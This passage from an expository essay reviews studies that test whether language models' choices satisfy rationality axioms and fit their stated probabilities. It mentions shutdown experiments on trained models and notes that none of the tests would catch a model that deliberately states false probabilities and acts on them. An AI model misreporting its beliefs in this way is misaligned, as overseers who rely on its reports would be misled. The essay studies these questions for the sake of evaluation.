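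The researchers compared every step of a ladder with the same 30 other statements, asking about each pair 20 times. If a model prefers each step to the one below it, it should choose the higher step over any given statement at least as often as it chooses the lower one. A ladder passes against a statement if this holds at every step.

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
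| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

The models understood which steps of a ladder were better than others. When Ajayi and colleagues asked them to choose between two steps of the same ladder, GPT-5.4 picked the better one 99% of the time, but it had trouble comparing those steps with something else.

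Reasoning helped five of the six models in the table, and it helped the smallest GPT-5.4 model most. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full-size GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, so size didn't reliably help. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that training small models on the output of large ones may make the small ones more coherent.

Three models from one family are weak evidence against a trend across 23 models. The two experiments also measured different things, since two outcomes drawn at random from a list of 500 usually differ a lot, while neighbouring steps on a ladder are very similar. The ladder test is also strict, because changing one of the 140 answers in a comparison can be enough to fail it. When Ajayi and her co-authors fitted the closest curve without reversals, it still accounted for about 93% of the variation on average. Larger models may therefore rank very different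 outcomes fairly consistently and still be unreliable when a small improvement matters.

The ladder test is lenient in that a model passes even if its answers never change. Opus 4.6 often chose the same option at every step. With reasoning, only 58% of its comparisons showed a statistically reliable trend, the lowest share of any configuration. Giving the same answer throughout can be sensible, since ending a famine may be better than any generator, however improved. But the 80% figure includes many cases that don't show whether the model responds to improvements.

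Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are the most advanced models tested, but they aren't the newest. The researchers used a later model, GPT-5.5, to check the ladders but didn't test it.

### Whether any test detects unranked pairs

Completeness means something different in each of three studies. Tak and colleagues check whether a model gives the same answer when the options swap places. Mazeika and colleagues measure how decisively a model chooses, averaged over both orders of the options, and call this a proxy for completeness. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* measures the probability that the model names one of the options offered.

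Here is how four agents would do on each measure.

| Agent | Same answer in both orders? | Decisive on average? | Names an option offered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It ranks the options equal, and tosses a coin only if "Indifferent" isn't allowed. | Yes | No | Yes |
| It leaves the options unranked and tosses a coin. | About half the time | No | Yes |
| It leaves the options unranked and always settles on the same one. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
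| It always names the option shown first. | No | No | Yes |

The first agent satisfies completeness but isn't decisive, while the third violates completeness but passes all three tests. None of these measures reliably detects an unranked pair.

An answer of "Indifferent" can hide the fact that a model hasn't ranked two options, as one example from Tak and colleagues shows. They asked a reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, to choose between $105 tomorrow and $100 today. It went back and forth about interest rates, wrote several times that it couldn't tell without knowing the rate, and answered "Indifferent". That could mean that the two options were equally good or only that the model couldn't compare them, and the allowed answers didn't distinguish between these.

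The small-improvement test could distinguish a tie from an unranked pair, and the ladders are nearly such a test. If a model fails a ladder by picking A over B, a better version, A+, over A, and then B over A+, Ajayi and colleagues conclude that its preferences form a cycle and so are intransitive. This follows if every pick expresses a preference. But a model that ranks neither A nor A+ against B still has to pick one option each time, so it can give these three answers without having circular preferences.

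The models mostly gave nearly the same answer in all 20 trials, so they weren't choosing at random. But a model could still choose consistently between two options it hasn't ranked, for instance by responding to a particular word. Failures were most common on ladders about religion and personal freedom, where people also find values hard to compare. This fits the idea that the models leave some options unranked, but only one ladder was about religion and only three were about personal freedom.

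A better test would let the model say that it ranks neither option higher and doesn't rank them equal. The tester would then improve one option slightly and ask again. The shutdown experiments came closer to this, because the trained models kept choosing almost at random between a short run and a long run with a better result.

### Transitivity when the answers vary

The transitivity axiom is stated for preferences, so it doesn't directly apply to a model that picks A over B in 70% of its answers. Testers therefore use probabilistic versions of the axiom, which apply to choice frequencies.

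| Version | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Weak | If the model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it picks A over C at least half the time. |
| Strong | Under the same conditions, it picks A over C at least as often as it picks A over B, and at least as often as it picks B over C. |
| High certainty | One ranking matches its answer to every pair at least 90% of the time. |
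| Mixture | Its answers could come from drawing a complete ranking at random each time and answering by it. |

A model can satisfy the mixture version and violate the weak one, or the reverse. Suppose a model makes each choice by drawing one of the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B with equal probability. It then picks A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each, much like Bales's board of three directors, so it satisfies the mixture version but violates the weak one. A model that always picks A over B and B over C, but picks A over C only half the time, satisfies the weak version. It violates the mixture version because any ranking with A above B and B above C also puts A above C.

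In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 on gambles from experiments on people. One set, which the psychologist Amos Tversky used in 1969, runs from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00, with the chance rising by 1/24 and the prize falling by 25 cents at each step. Someone might choose in a cycle by taking the bigger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, because their chances differ so little, but taking the better chance when comparing the two ends.

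The researchers used five sets of gambles, described each pair in six formats and both orders, and collected 60,000 choices. For each language model, set and format, they calculated whether the answers fitted each of the weak and mixture versions of transitivity better than a statistical model that allows any pattern of choice. Of 600 results, only 11 gave substantial evidence against transitivity, ten of them against the mixture version. All 11 came from models that Meta had trained further to hold conversations or follow instructions, and seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct.

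These transitive results don't show that a model compared the gambles, because Song and colleagues combined the answers from both presentation orders. A model that always chose the gamble shown first would appear to pick every gamble half the time, which satisfies both versions of transitivity.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song et al., 2026) kept the two orders of presentation separate. The researchers asked five models which of two situations was morally worse. Each situation violated one of seven principles, such as physical care, fairness or loyalty, which makes 21 pairs of principles. With six levels of severity and two orders, this produced 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 in all. The researchers read the probability of each answer directly, so they had to turn reasoning off and exclude Anthropic's Claude, which doesn't provide these probabilities.

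| Version of transitivity | All five models (of 60 sets) | GPT-5.2 alone (of 12 sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 36 | 10 |
| High certainty | 8 | 6 |
| Mixture | 13 | 5 |

Wasson and colleagues conclude that most of these models don't yet have the structure that a competent moral judge would need. But 36 passes out of 60 on the weak version show that the answers have a lot of structure. With 21 pairs, there are about two million possible patterns of majority choice and only 5,040 fit a ranking, so random answers would pass about once in 400 sets.

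Some of that structure may come from the order in which the situations are shown rather than from moral preferences. Suppose a tester draws pairs of situations from a fixed list and always shows the one higher on the list first. A model that always picks the first situation will then seem to rank the whole list from top to bottom, and swapping the order within each pair will reverse the ranking. In one set, xAI's Grok came close to this. It ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and second from last in the other, and most of the rest of its ranking also reversed.

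In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity, swapping the positions of the situations changed the rankings or the violations. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, giving the same result in three of its six cases. Order also affects people's moral choices, and Wasson and colleagues don't claim that it affects models more.

The instability disappeared when Wasson and her co-authors averaged each model's answers over all severities and both orders. Four of the five models then satisfied the weak and mixture versions, and ranked physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. The researchers call this an artefact and warn that any study that averages in this way can find a consistent ranking where none exists.

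Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over the two orders, so the warning applies to part of their method. They can reply that averaging is a sensible way to remove any bias towards the first option, which is a good reply if the aim is to find out what the model values overall. But someone who asks a model for moral advice usually asks once, in one order, and the average is a poor guide to the answer they will get.

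*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) used the strong version to test whether inconsistent answers are just noise around one ranking, and rejected this idea for nearly every combination of model and dataset. But a model can violate the strong version without having a cycle. For example, it might pick A over B every time, A over C 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. These answers fit a single ranking of A, B and C, with more noise about C. The result therefore counts against theories that give every option the same amount of noise, but it doesn't directly refute the scale in "Utility Engineering", which gives each outcome its own variance.

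### Shopping on a budget

Economists also test consistency with purchases instead of choices between two options. The agent gets a budget and a list of prices, and decides how much of each good to buy. The tester then changes the prices and asks again.

If the agent buys one bundle of goods when it could have afforded another, its choice reveals that it finds the first at least as good. If the other bundle was cheaper, the agent must strictly prefer the first, assuming it wants more of at least some goods. Otherwise it would have bought the cheaper bundle and spent the change on more of those goods. Purchases violate the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) if the preferences they reveal contradict each other, directly or through a chain of other purchases.

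Two purchases are enough to violate it.

| Prices | What the agent buys | What it pays | Price of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples $2, oranges $1 | 4 apples and 2 oranges | $10 | $8 |
| Apples $1, oranges $2 | 2 apples and 4 oranges | $10 | $8 |

The first purchase reveals a strict preference for the bundle with four apples, and the second reveals the opposite.

An efficiency index measures how serious the conflict is. The tester reduces the budget used to work out what else the agent could have bought, and finds the largest fraction of the original budget at which the conflict disappears. At 80%, or $8, the other bundle costs exactly as much as the reduced budget, so neither purchase reveals a strict preference. The index is 0.8, which means roughly that the agent wasted up to a fifth of its money. An agent whose purchases don't conflict scores 1.

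The economist Sydney Afriat proved that purchases satisfy GARP if and only if they can be explained by a utility function that increases with the amount of each good. As Andrews points out, this lets a tester check a finite set of answers without knowing what the model should want. Passing the test shows that a complete ranking could explain the purchases, but the model may not have such a ranking. The test also relies on the assumption that the model wants more of each good, which is safer for a shopper than for an agent such as a twitching robot.

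In 2023, Chen and colleagues gave this test to GPT-3.5, now several generations old, using questions about risk, payments at different times, sharing with others, and food. According to Andrews, the average index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than for people in similar experiments. An index of 0.997 means that cutting the budget by 0.3% would remove the conflicts. But the model chose between only two goods at a time and faced fairly few budgets. More goods and budgets would create many more ways to be inconsistent, and models can answer far more questions than people are willing to.

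### From inconsistency to money pumps

A trader could make $4 from the shopper in the table by buying the bundle with four apples when it costs $8, selling it to the shopper when it costs $10, and doing the same with the other bundle. Some economists prefer to measure inconsistency by how much money a trader could extract this way. Andrews notes that such a measure is positive exactly when the purchases violate GARP, while the efficiency index can miss a violation if two bundles cost the same. However, the money measure can jump after a tiny change in what the agent buys, which makes it awkward to use in training.

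Andrews reports that Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) found that traders can use money pumps to exploit language models' circular preferences, and Dutch books to exploit their inconsistent probabilities.

The simple three-cent pump works on any model that has circular preferences and answers each offer without knowing about the others. Many tests put models in this position. Song and colleagues, for example, made sure that no choice could influence the next. Such a model can't use foresight, and it can't follow Thornley's policy because it has no record of what it has turned down. Its losses are a real problem for anyone who deploys it this way, but they don't show how it would trade if it knew the whole series of offers in advance, which is the case Gustafsson's argument concerns.

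### Attitudes to risk

Caution about money doesn't violate the axioms, so tests of a model's risk attitudes can't show on their own that it is irrational, though they can show whether those attitudes are stable.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* asked twelve models to choose between investments described only by their expected return and how much that return varies. One question offered an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, or 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The models had to answer without reasoning first. All twelve were risk-averse, but to different degrees, so a client's savings could be invested quite differently depending on which company's model gave the advice.

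The models ranked investments almost perfectly transitively and never favoured one that was worse in both respects. But an investment's position on the menu could change how much they valued it. Adding a clearly worse third investment could also change how strongly they preferred one of the original two. Economists call this second effect a violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition on menus that is distinct from the substitution axiom. The effect rarely changed which investment the models preferred, except when two were nearly tied.

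Tak and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B, by contrast, was almost neutral towards risk when it reasoned before choosing. It took a gamble when the average payout was higher than the sure amount and refused when it was lower, although it had not been told to maximise money in these questions. It also showed little sign of the loss aversion common in people, who tend to mind losing $10 more than they enjoy winning $10. Reasoning may account for part of the difference between the two studies, but they also used different models and questions.

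Qwen3-4B strongly preferred a gamble with a known 50% chance of winning to one with unknown odds. This resembles Ellsberg's problem, but one such choice doesn't violate the axioms, because the model might assign the unknown gamble a lower chance of winning. To show a violation, a tester would have to add a second choice, as Ellsberg did.

Developers can change a model's initial attitude to risk through training. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* also trained an open model towards chosen levels of risk aversion, and the model's choices closely matched those levels.

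A model with a stable attitude to investments may still value things inconsistently when the question takes another form. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) asked six models for numerical valuations in different ways and tested whether each model's answers could all come from one utility scale in dollars. None of the six passed. The differences between a model's answers were often large compared with the price, and some reversed which offer it preferred. A shopping assistant could therefore recommend a different product depending on the form of the question it used to value each one.

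The test assumes that everything has a finite price and that an extra dollar is always worth the same. Chris, who was a dollar short of the price of his toy, didn't value every dollar equally. An agent might also refuse to sell a family photograph at any price because more money makes almost no difference to it beyond a certain point. Both could satisfy all four axioms, but no scale of this kind would fit their answers.

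## Whether language models' choices fit their beliefs

A language model whose choices satisfied all four axioms could still act against its beliefs, as the party planner did when it put the chance of rain at 90% but booked the lawn. To detect this fault, a tester has to find out both what the model believes and what it chooses. The tester can ask the model for a probability, but the model's choices may not be based on the number it gives.

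### Whether there is a belief to measure

Hofweber and colleagues hold that a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs, but that rewarding it for truthful answers can give it beliefs. Connecting the model to a camera might also work, as might training it on text that developers selected for being true, but not on text that merely happens to be true.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) warn against inferring how a system works from the goal of its training. Evolution favoured humans who left more descendants, and humans came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped them leave descendants. A model might likewise track the truth because this helps it predict text. Hofweber and colleagues accept that a model might do this, but they don't count it as belief, because the purpose of tracking the truth would still be to predict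 text.

Herrmann and Levinstein judge a representation by what it does inside the model, which a tester can investigate without having to decide what the training was for. They propose four standards, each of which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

| Standard | What it requires | A way to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right about things the model should know. | It marks "Paris is the capital of France" as false. |
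| Coherence | It roughly obeys logic and probability, and doesn't change when the wording does. | It marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true and "the dog is to the left of the cup" as false. |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading it works for every subject. | It works for the sizes of numbers but not for the locations of cities. |
| Use | It guides what the model writes. | Altering it makes no difference to the model's answers. |

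Researchers look for such representations with probes, separate programs meant to read a model's beliefs from its internal activity. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built probes that picked out true sentences with high accuracy, but their sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had probably found some other feature that the true sentences shared. Coherence isn't enough to show that a representation is a belief either, since a representation of what is true in a novel could be perfectly coherent.

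Herrmann and Levinstein study models' internal activity partly because they think behaviour provides too little evidence. Economists pay people for accurate forecasts, but nobody can pay a model, and it is unclear whether one would care about money. They also wrote in 2024 that language models do no long-term planning and have few ways to affect the world, which is no longer true. Most tests that connect beliefs to choices use only what a model writes, so outsiders can run them on commercial models whose internal activity they can't see.

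### Reading a credence from yes and no

Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to measure credence that doesn't require the model to write a number. The tester asks "Is it the case that it will rain tomorrow?" and adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to all the ways of agreeing, such as "yes", "yeah" and "indeed". The tester does the same for all the ways of disagreeing. Then

credence = probability of agreeing / (probability of agreeing + probability of disagreeing).

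Suppose the model has a 50% chance of answering "yes", a 4% chance of agreeing in other words, a 6% chance of disagreeing, and a 40% chance of saying that it can't predict the weather. Its credence in rain is 0.54/0.60, or 0.9. The probability of "yes" alone would give 0.5, which is lower mostly because the model often avoids the question.

The formula doesn't force the credences in rain and no rain to add up to 1, so a tester can use it to detect incoherence. Hofweber and colleagues count answers such as "I'm quite sure it will rain" only as agreement that it will rain, so that they can check separately whether a model that claims to be sure has a high credence.

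However, the ratio may measure something other than strength of belief. Someone who thinks rain is 70% likely and has to answer yes or no may well answer "yes" every time. The method would assign a credence of 1 to a model that answered this way. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that the method also fails for a model that has learned to lie. Most testers instead ask the model to state a probability.

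### How incoherent the stated probabilities are

In 2024, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths found that several now-old families of language models gave systematically incoherent probabilities. In 2025, Paleka and co-authors checked whether models' forecasts of an event were consistent with their forecasts of its negation, and ran similar checks on combined events and conditional probabilities. According to Andrews, they found substantial inconsistencies even in models that reasoned at length before answering. More consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate.

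A theorem by the philosopher James Joyce helps explain why coherence and accuracy might go together. Suppose a model has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. We can measure its error by adding the squared distances between each credence and the truth, which is 1 or 0. The error is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 have an error of 0.50 in either case, so they are more accurate. Joyce proved that for every incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is sure to be more accurate by this measure. Unlike a Dutch book, this argument doesn't require the model to bet or to care about money.

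Andrews measures a model's incoherence by the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee by buying or selling tickets at the model's stated probabilities. The bettor chooses how to divide the stakes among bets whose sizes add up to at most 1, and the guaranteed profit is the bettor's profit in the worst case.

If the model's credences in rain and no rain are both 0.6, the bettor sells it half a ticket on each, for 0.3 apiece. Exactly one of the half-tickets pays out 0.5, so the bettor keeps 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. An uneven split would lower the profit either if it rains or if it doesn't, so the measure is 0.1. A standard algorithm can do the same calculation for many related events without knowing which of them happened, and the result is 0 exactly when the credences are coherent.

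This measure can understate errors about rare events. Suppose a model gives a dam a 0.1% chance of failing under one wording of the question and a 1% chance under another. The guaranteed profit is only 0.0045, less than a twentieth of the figure for the two credences of 0.6, but an engineer might worry much more about the tenfold disagreement over the dam.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested coherence in medical cases. Suppose a model puts a patient's chance of heart disease at 30%. It also puts the chance of a certain abnormality at 50%, and the chance of disease at 40% with the abnormality and 10% without it. The last three answers imply a 25% chance of disease, not 30%. The researchers asked such questions of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 with different amounts of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout. The gaps between stated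 and implied probabilities were usually much larger than those of a simple statistical model that had learned the true probabilities from data. None of the language models was consistently the best.

Training can reduce incoherence, even as a side effect. Andrews describes an experiment by Chandak and co-authors in which rewarding a model for accurate forecasts also made its forecasts more consistent with each other.

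But incoherence that remains after training is hard to interpret. A model might have contradictory credences because it reasons badly, or because it has accurately learned from contradictory text. To separate these explanations, Peter Hase and co-authors trained a new model on partly artificial text whose incoherence they controlled. Hofweber and colleagues report that the model's probabilities tracked the incoherence of the text. This is hard to repeat with a commercial model because its training text is too large to check for contradictions.

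### Whether models act on their own estimates

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models contracts to write short computer programs. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. The model stated its chance of success on each contract, then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the program and learned whether it had succeeded. Each run contained nine contracts, and the researchers chose the tasks so that a model had a 50% chance of being able to do each one.

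If a model acts on its estimates, it should accept a contract when its stated chance of success is above some cut-off and decline when that chance is below it. The cut-off may depend on how much the model has already earned, so Barkan and colleagues found the best-fitting one for each level of earnings. These cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all the decisions.

The researchers then used the cut-offs to work out each model's utility function. If a model has earned w dollars and its cut-off is p, then at a stated chance of exactly p it should be indifferent between accepting and declining:

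p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w).

Suppose the cut-off is 60% when the model has earned nothing. Set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. Then 0.6 + 0.4 × u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) = −1.5. Losing a dollar lowers this model's utility one and a half times as much as gaining a dollar raises it. In the experiment, every model was cautious and had a utility that rose with its earnings. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions were roughly rational given the models' estimates of their chances of success. Those estimates were too high, and on average they stayed above 50% even after the models had failed about half the time.

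This evidence is weaker than it looks. The equation implies that p times the value of the next dollar equals (1 − p) times the value of the last one. Any cut-off strictly between 0% and 100% therefore produces a utility function that rises with earnings, so finding such a function adds nothing to the evidence from the cut-offs. The cut-offs can also fit well even if a model ignores its estimates. For example, if a model accepted 95% of its contracts, a cut-off below all its estimates would correctly predict 95% of its decisions.

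The models also wrote the estimate and then the decision in the same reply, with reasoning switched off. A model could therefore have chosen the decision that best fit the number it had just written.

One model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, became much more selective as it gained experience. By the fifth contract it accepted only about half of the offers, and its profits rose, although its stated chances of success had fallen much less than its acceptance rate. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to strong risk aversion. The instructions may also be partly responsible. They told the model to maximise profit, which means accepting any contract with a better than 50% chance of success, but also to decline contracts it wasn't confident about and to be more careful after failures. Perhaps the model had also learned from its failures that its chances were lower, and this affected its decisions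 more than it affected the chances it stated.

### Whether stated probabilities account for choices

Yamin and colleagues asked a model about the same patient in separate conversations to avoid the problem of a single reply. In one, the model stated the probability that the patient had a condition. In another, it could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

One test is whether a model's choices contain information that its stated probabilities leave out. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses it in 20 of them. If those 20 have the disease more often than the other 80, the model's choices reflect something about the patients that the 30% doesn't. This shouldn't happen if the stated probabilities are the model's credences, even if the model chooses partly at random.

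The model's choices should also move in the right direction. As the stated probability of disease rises, the model should shift towards actions that are better if the patient has the disease.

All 16 combinations of four models and four medical tasks failed the check for extra information. To measure the effect, the researchers predicted who had each condition, first from the model's stated probability alone and then from the probability and the model's choice together. Adding the choice reduced the average error by about 15% for Llama 4 Scout and by 5% or 6% for the other models, with wide margins of uncertainty. Choices clearly moved in the right direction in nine combinations and clearly failed to in one, Llama on fever in children. The other six were inconclusive.

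Failing a test because its choices carry information that its stated probabilities lack doesn't prove that a model is hiding information. If its answers vary a little from one conversation to the next, its stated probability and its choice may both be imperfect measurements of the same belief. The choice then adds information, just as a second thermometer reading adds to the first.

Passing both checks can also mislead. Suppose the party planner books the lawn unless it states a chance of rain above 95%. It passes because its choices depend only on the stated chance and change in the right direction as that chance rises. The checks make no assumptions about what an agent values, so they can't rule out that the planner values lawn parties very highly. Yamin and colleagues prove that no check can do better without such assumptions, because the stated probabilities, choices and outcomes of any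 agent that passes both checks match those of some roughly rational agent that believes what it states.

### One set of credences and one utility function

Another approach is to ignore stated probabilities and infer credences and values together from choices. In 2015, the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito found a condition that a finite set of purchases meets exactly when one set of credences and one utility function can explain them all. The utility function must never value an extra dollar more when the agent is richer.

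Suppose an agent buys tickets that each pay $1 in one kind of weather.

| Round | Budget | Price of a rain ticket | Price of a dry ticket | What the agent buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | 60 cents | 40 cents | 12 rain, 7 dry |
| 2 | $20 | 50 cents | 50 cents | 15 rain, 25 dry |

These purchases satisfy GARP, the economists' test for consistent shopping, because the second bundle would have cost $19 in round 1, when the agent had only $10. But no single credence in rain fits both rounds. In round 1 the agent buys more rain tickets than dry ones even though rain tickets cost more, which makes sense only if its credence in rain is at least 60%. In round 2 the prices are equal and it buys more dry tickets, so its credence in rain is at most 50%.

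Echenique and Saito's condition finds such conflicts in any number of rounds and states:

1. Pair up payoffs from the data, with the larger one first. In the example, pair the $12 for rain in round 1 with the $7 for dry weather in round 1, and the $25 for dry weather in round 2 with the $15 for rain in round 2.
2. Check that the list is balanced. Each kind of weather must come first as often as it comes second, and so must each round.
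3. For each pair, divide the ticket price for the first payoff by the ticket price for the second. Multiply the results. Here, (60/40) × (50/50) = 1.5.
4. The purchases pass if no balanced list gives a product above 1. These purchases fail.

The condition works because an agent that maximises expected utility buys tickets until

price = credence × value of an extra dollar / a number that is fixed within each round.

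That number is the value of having another dollar to spend on tickets. In a balanced list, every credence and every round's number appears as often in the numerator as in the denominator, so they all cancel. Each remaining ratio divides the value of an extra dollar at the larger payoff by its value at the smaller one. None of these ratios can be above 1, so their product can't be either. Echenique and Saito also proved the converse, that suitable credences and utilities exist whenever the purchases pass the test.

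Andrews turns the condition into a score by shrinking the larger payoff in every pair by the same factor until the conflict disappears. In the example, the conflict disappears at 0.6, which shrinks the $25 to $15, so it is no longer larger than the payoff it is paired with. Purchases that satisfy the condition score 1.

The condition assumes that a dollar has the same value in rain and in dry weather. An agent that spent its first few dollars on necessities and the rest on trips outdoors might make the purchases in the table without changing its credence. Echenique and Saito give a weaker condition for agents like this.

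Andrews wrote in August 2026 that there appear to be no tests of whether language models satisfy the condition. Such a test would take few resources to run and could detect a model whose purchases are consistent but whose credence in rain changes with its budget. It wouldn't detect the original party planner, which states a credence of 90% but whose choices all fit a credence of 20%.

### Irrational choices or inaccurate reports

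Suppose a model reports a 60% chance of an event but refuses a bet that would win $2 if the event happens and lose $1 if it doesn't. The model may believe the 60% and irrationally act against it, or the 60% may not be its belief. For example, its developers might have rewarded it for stating probabilities that users liked, without changing what guides its choices. Under an attitude-based standard, there would then be reason to criticise the report but not the choice.

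Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat a model's stated probabilities and its choices as evidence of an underlying belief. They asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Three of the questions asked how likely something was, and thirteen asked for a decision. Smolin and Wilder assumed that a model's belief about each case was a single number between 0 and 1, and that a higher number made the corresponding actions more likely. They estimated this number from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

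For the most capable models, these predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Allowing two underlying numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, a single stated probability improved on guessing by over 90% as much as all the other answers combined. It did much worse for weak models, whose decisions were also less consistent with each other.

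Similar answers might not reflect a shared belief, since 16 doctors who read the same patient's notes would also give similar answers without sharing one. In another experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models write several separate pieces of reasoning about the same case and answer questions after each one. Answers that followed the same piece of reasoning generally predicted each other better than answers that followed different pieces. The facts of the case were the same throughout, so they can't explain the difference.

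About half of the variation in the stated probabilities for a case came from differences in the reasoning the model had written. A model that states a probability in one conversation and makes a choice in another may therefore have reached a different belief in each, and acted consistently with each belief at the time. This could explain some of the mismatch that Yamin and colleagues found.

The party planner's stated chances of rain might predict its bookings very well even if it always needed a 95% chance to move indoors, so accurate prediction doesn't show that a model acts at the right cut-off. Smolin and Wilder therefore also gave the models explicit goals. They described the same decision as a rule to act whenever the chance is above one third, as a choice in which a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or as a bet that wins two points or loses one. An agent that maximises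 expected points should act the same way in all three versions. The strongest model they examined closely, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, came close to the instructed cut-offs in each. Weaker models often needed a higher chance to act when the decision was described as a bet.

For the best models, on single questions like these, a stated probability is a good guide to the belief behind the choices, so a large mismatch between the probability and a choice would be a reason to look for a fault in the decision. With weaker models, the source of a mismatch is harder to identify. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models have degrees of belief but don't hold them as probabilities, so they can go wrong in different ways when they turn a belief into a number or a decision. Smolin and Wilder also point out that reluctance to bet could be ordinary caution about risk.

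None of these tests would detect a model that deliberately stated a false probability and made choices consistent with it. Yamin and colleagues note this limitation in their own method, and it is the strongest reason to keep developing the internal tests that Herrmann and Levinstein recommend.

Where deception isn't a concern, a well-chosen extra question can often show whether a model declined a contract because it was cautious about losing money or because it didn't believe its stated probability of success. Suppose Claude Sonnet 3.5 gives itself an 80% chance of writing a correct program but declines the contract. A tester could offer it a choice between $1 if the program works and $1 if it draws a winning ball from an urn where 65 of the 100 balls win. The prizes are the same, so caution about losing money shouldn't affect the choice. A model that believed its 80% estimate would choose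 the program, while one whose real estimate was 55% would choose the urn.

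## Whether the agent is the model, the conversation or the role

Suppose a model gives an 80% chance of success in one conversation, and in another turns down a bet that would be good at that probability. A tester can call this irrational only if both answers came from the same agent, since two people who answered this way would just disagree with each other. Every test of coherence, whether of choices alone or of choices and beliefs together, therefore requires deciding which answers belong to one agent.

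When a person makes a choice, there is rarely any doubt about who the agent is. But a language model can hold thousands of conversations at once, without being able to see in one what it wrote in another, and it can play an economist in one and a pirate in the next. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) raises the question of whether "the LLM" means the underlying model, such as GPT-5, or its many running instances.

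### A model that gives its likeliest answer

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that if the agent is the model, its choices must be incoherent. He starts from the fact that a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, then uses those probabilities to pick its output. It can always give the most likely answer, or it can sample, as chatbots usually do. Sampling draws an answer at random, with more likely answers coming up more often.

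He also assumes that an ideally rational model's token probabilities track the meaning of sentences, which he calls semantic coherence. The probability of "yes" to "Is A true?" must equal the probability of "no" to "Is A not true?", and the probabilities for "A or B" must fit those for A and for B. One reason to want this is the reversal curse, where a model that had learned that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space could fail to answer "Who was the first woman in space?"

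Now let A and B be claims that can't both be true, such as wins for two of the horses in a race.

| Question | Probability of "yes" | Probability of "no" | Likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is A true? | 0.4 | 0.6 | No |
| Is B true? | 0.4 | 0.6 | No |
| Is A or B true? | 0.8 | 0.2 | Yes |

The probabilities are perfectly coherent, but a model that gives its likeliest answer denies A, denies B and affirms "A or B".

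This isn't obviously irrational. Someone at the races who had to answer yes or no would say the same, and nobody would accuse them of contradiction, because each answer is only a best guess. Some philosophers think that many ordinary assertions are such guesses. Goldstein accepts that the table won't trouble these philosophers, so he moves on to bets and choices.

### From guesses to bets and choices

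Suppose the model is unsure which of three forecasts is right.

| Probability that this forecast is right | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

The model outputs 30% when asked how likely A is, because that answer has a probability of 0.4 and the other two have 0.3 each. It outputs 40% for B for the same reason. But two of the three forecasts put "A or B" at 30%, and their combined probability is 0.6, so the model outputs 30% for that too. If it trades $100 tickets at these prices, it buys tickets on A and B for a total of $70 and sells one on "A or B" for $30. Any payouts cancel out, so it loses $40 whatever happens. A person in the same position could take the weighted average of the forecasts, which gives 21% for A, 25% for B and a coherent 46% for "A or B".

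Goldstein's argument about preferences works the same way. Suppose the model's probabilities are spread over four rankings of the options A, B and C.

| Ranking, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 |

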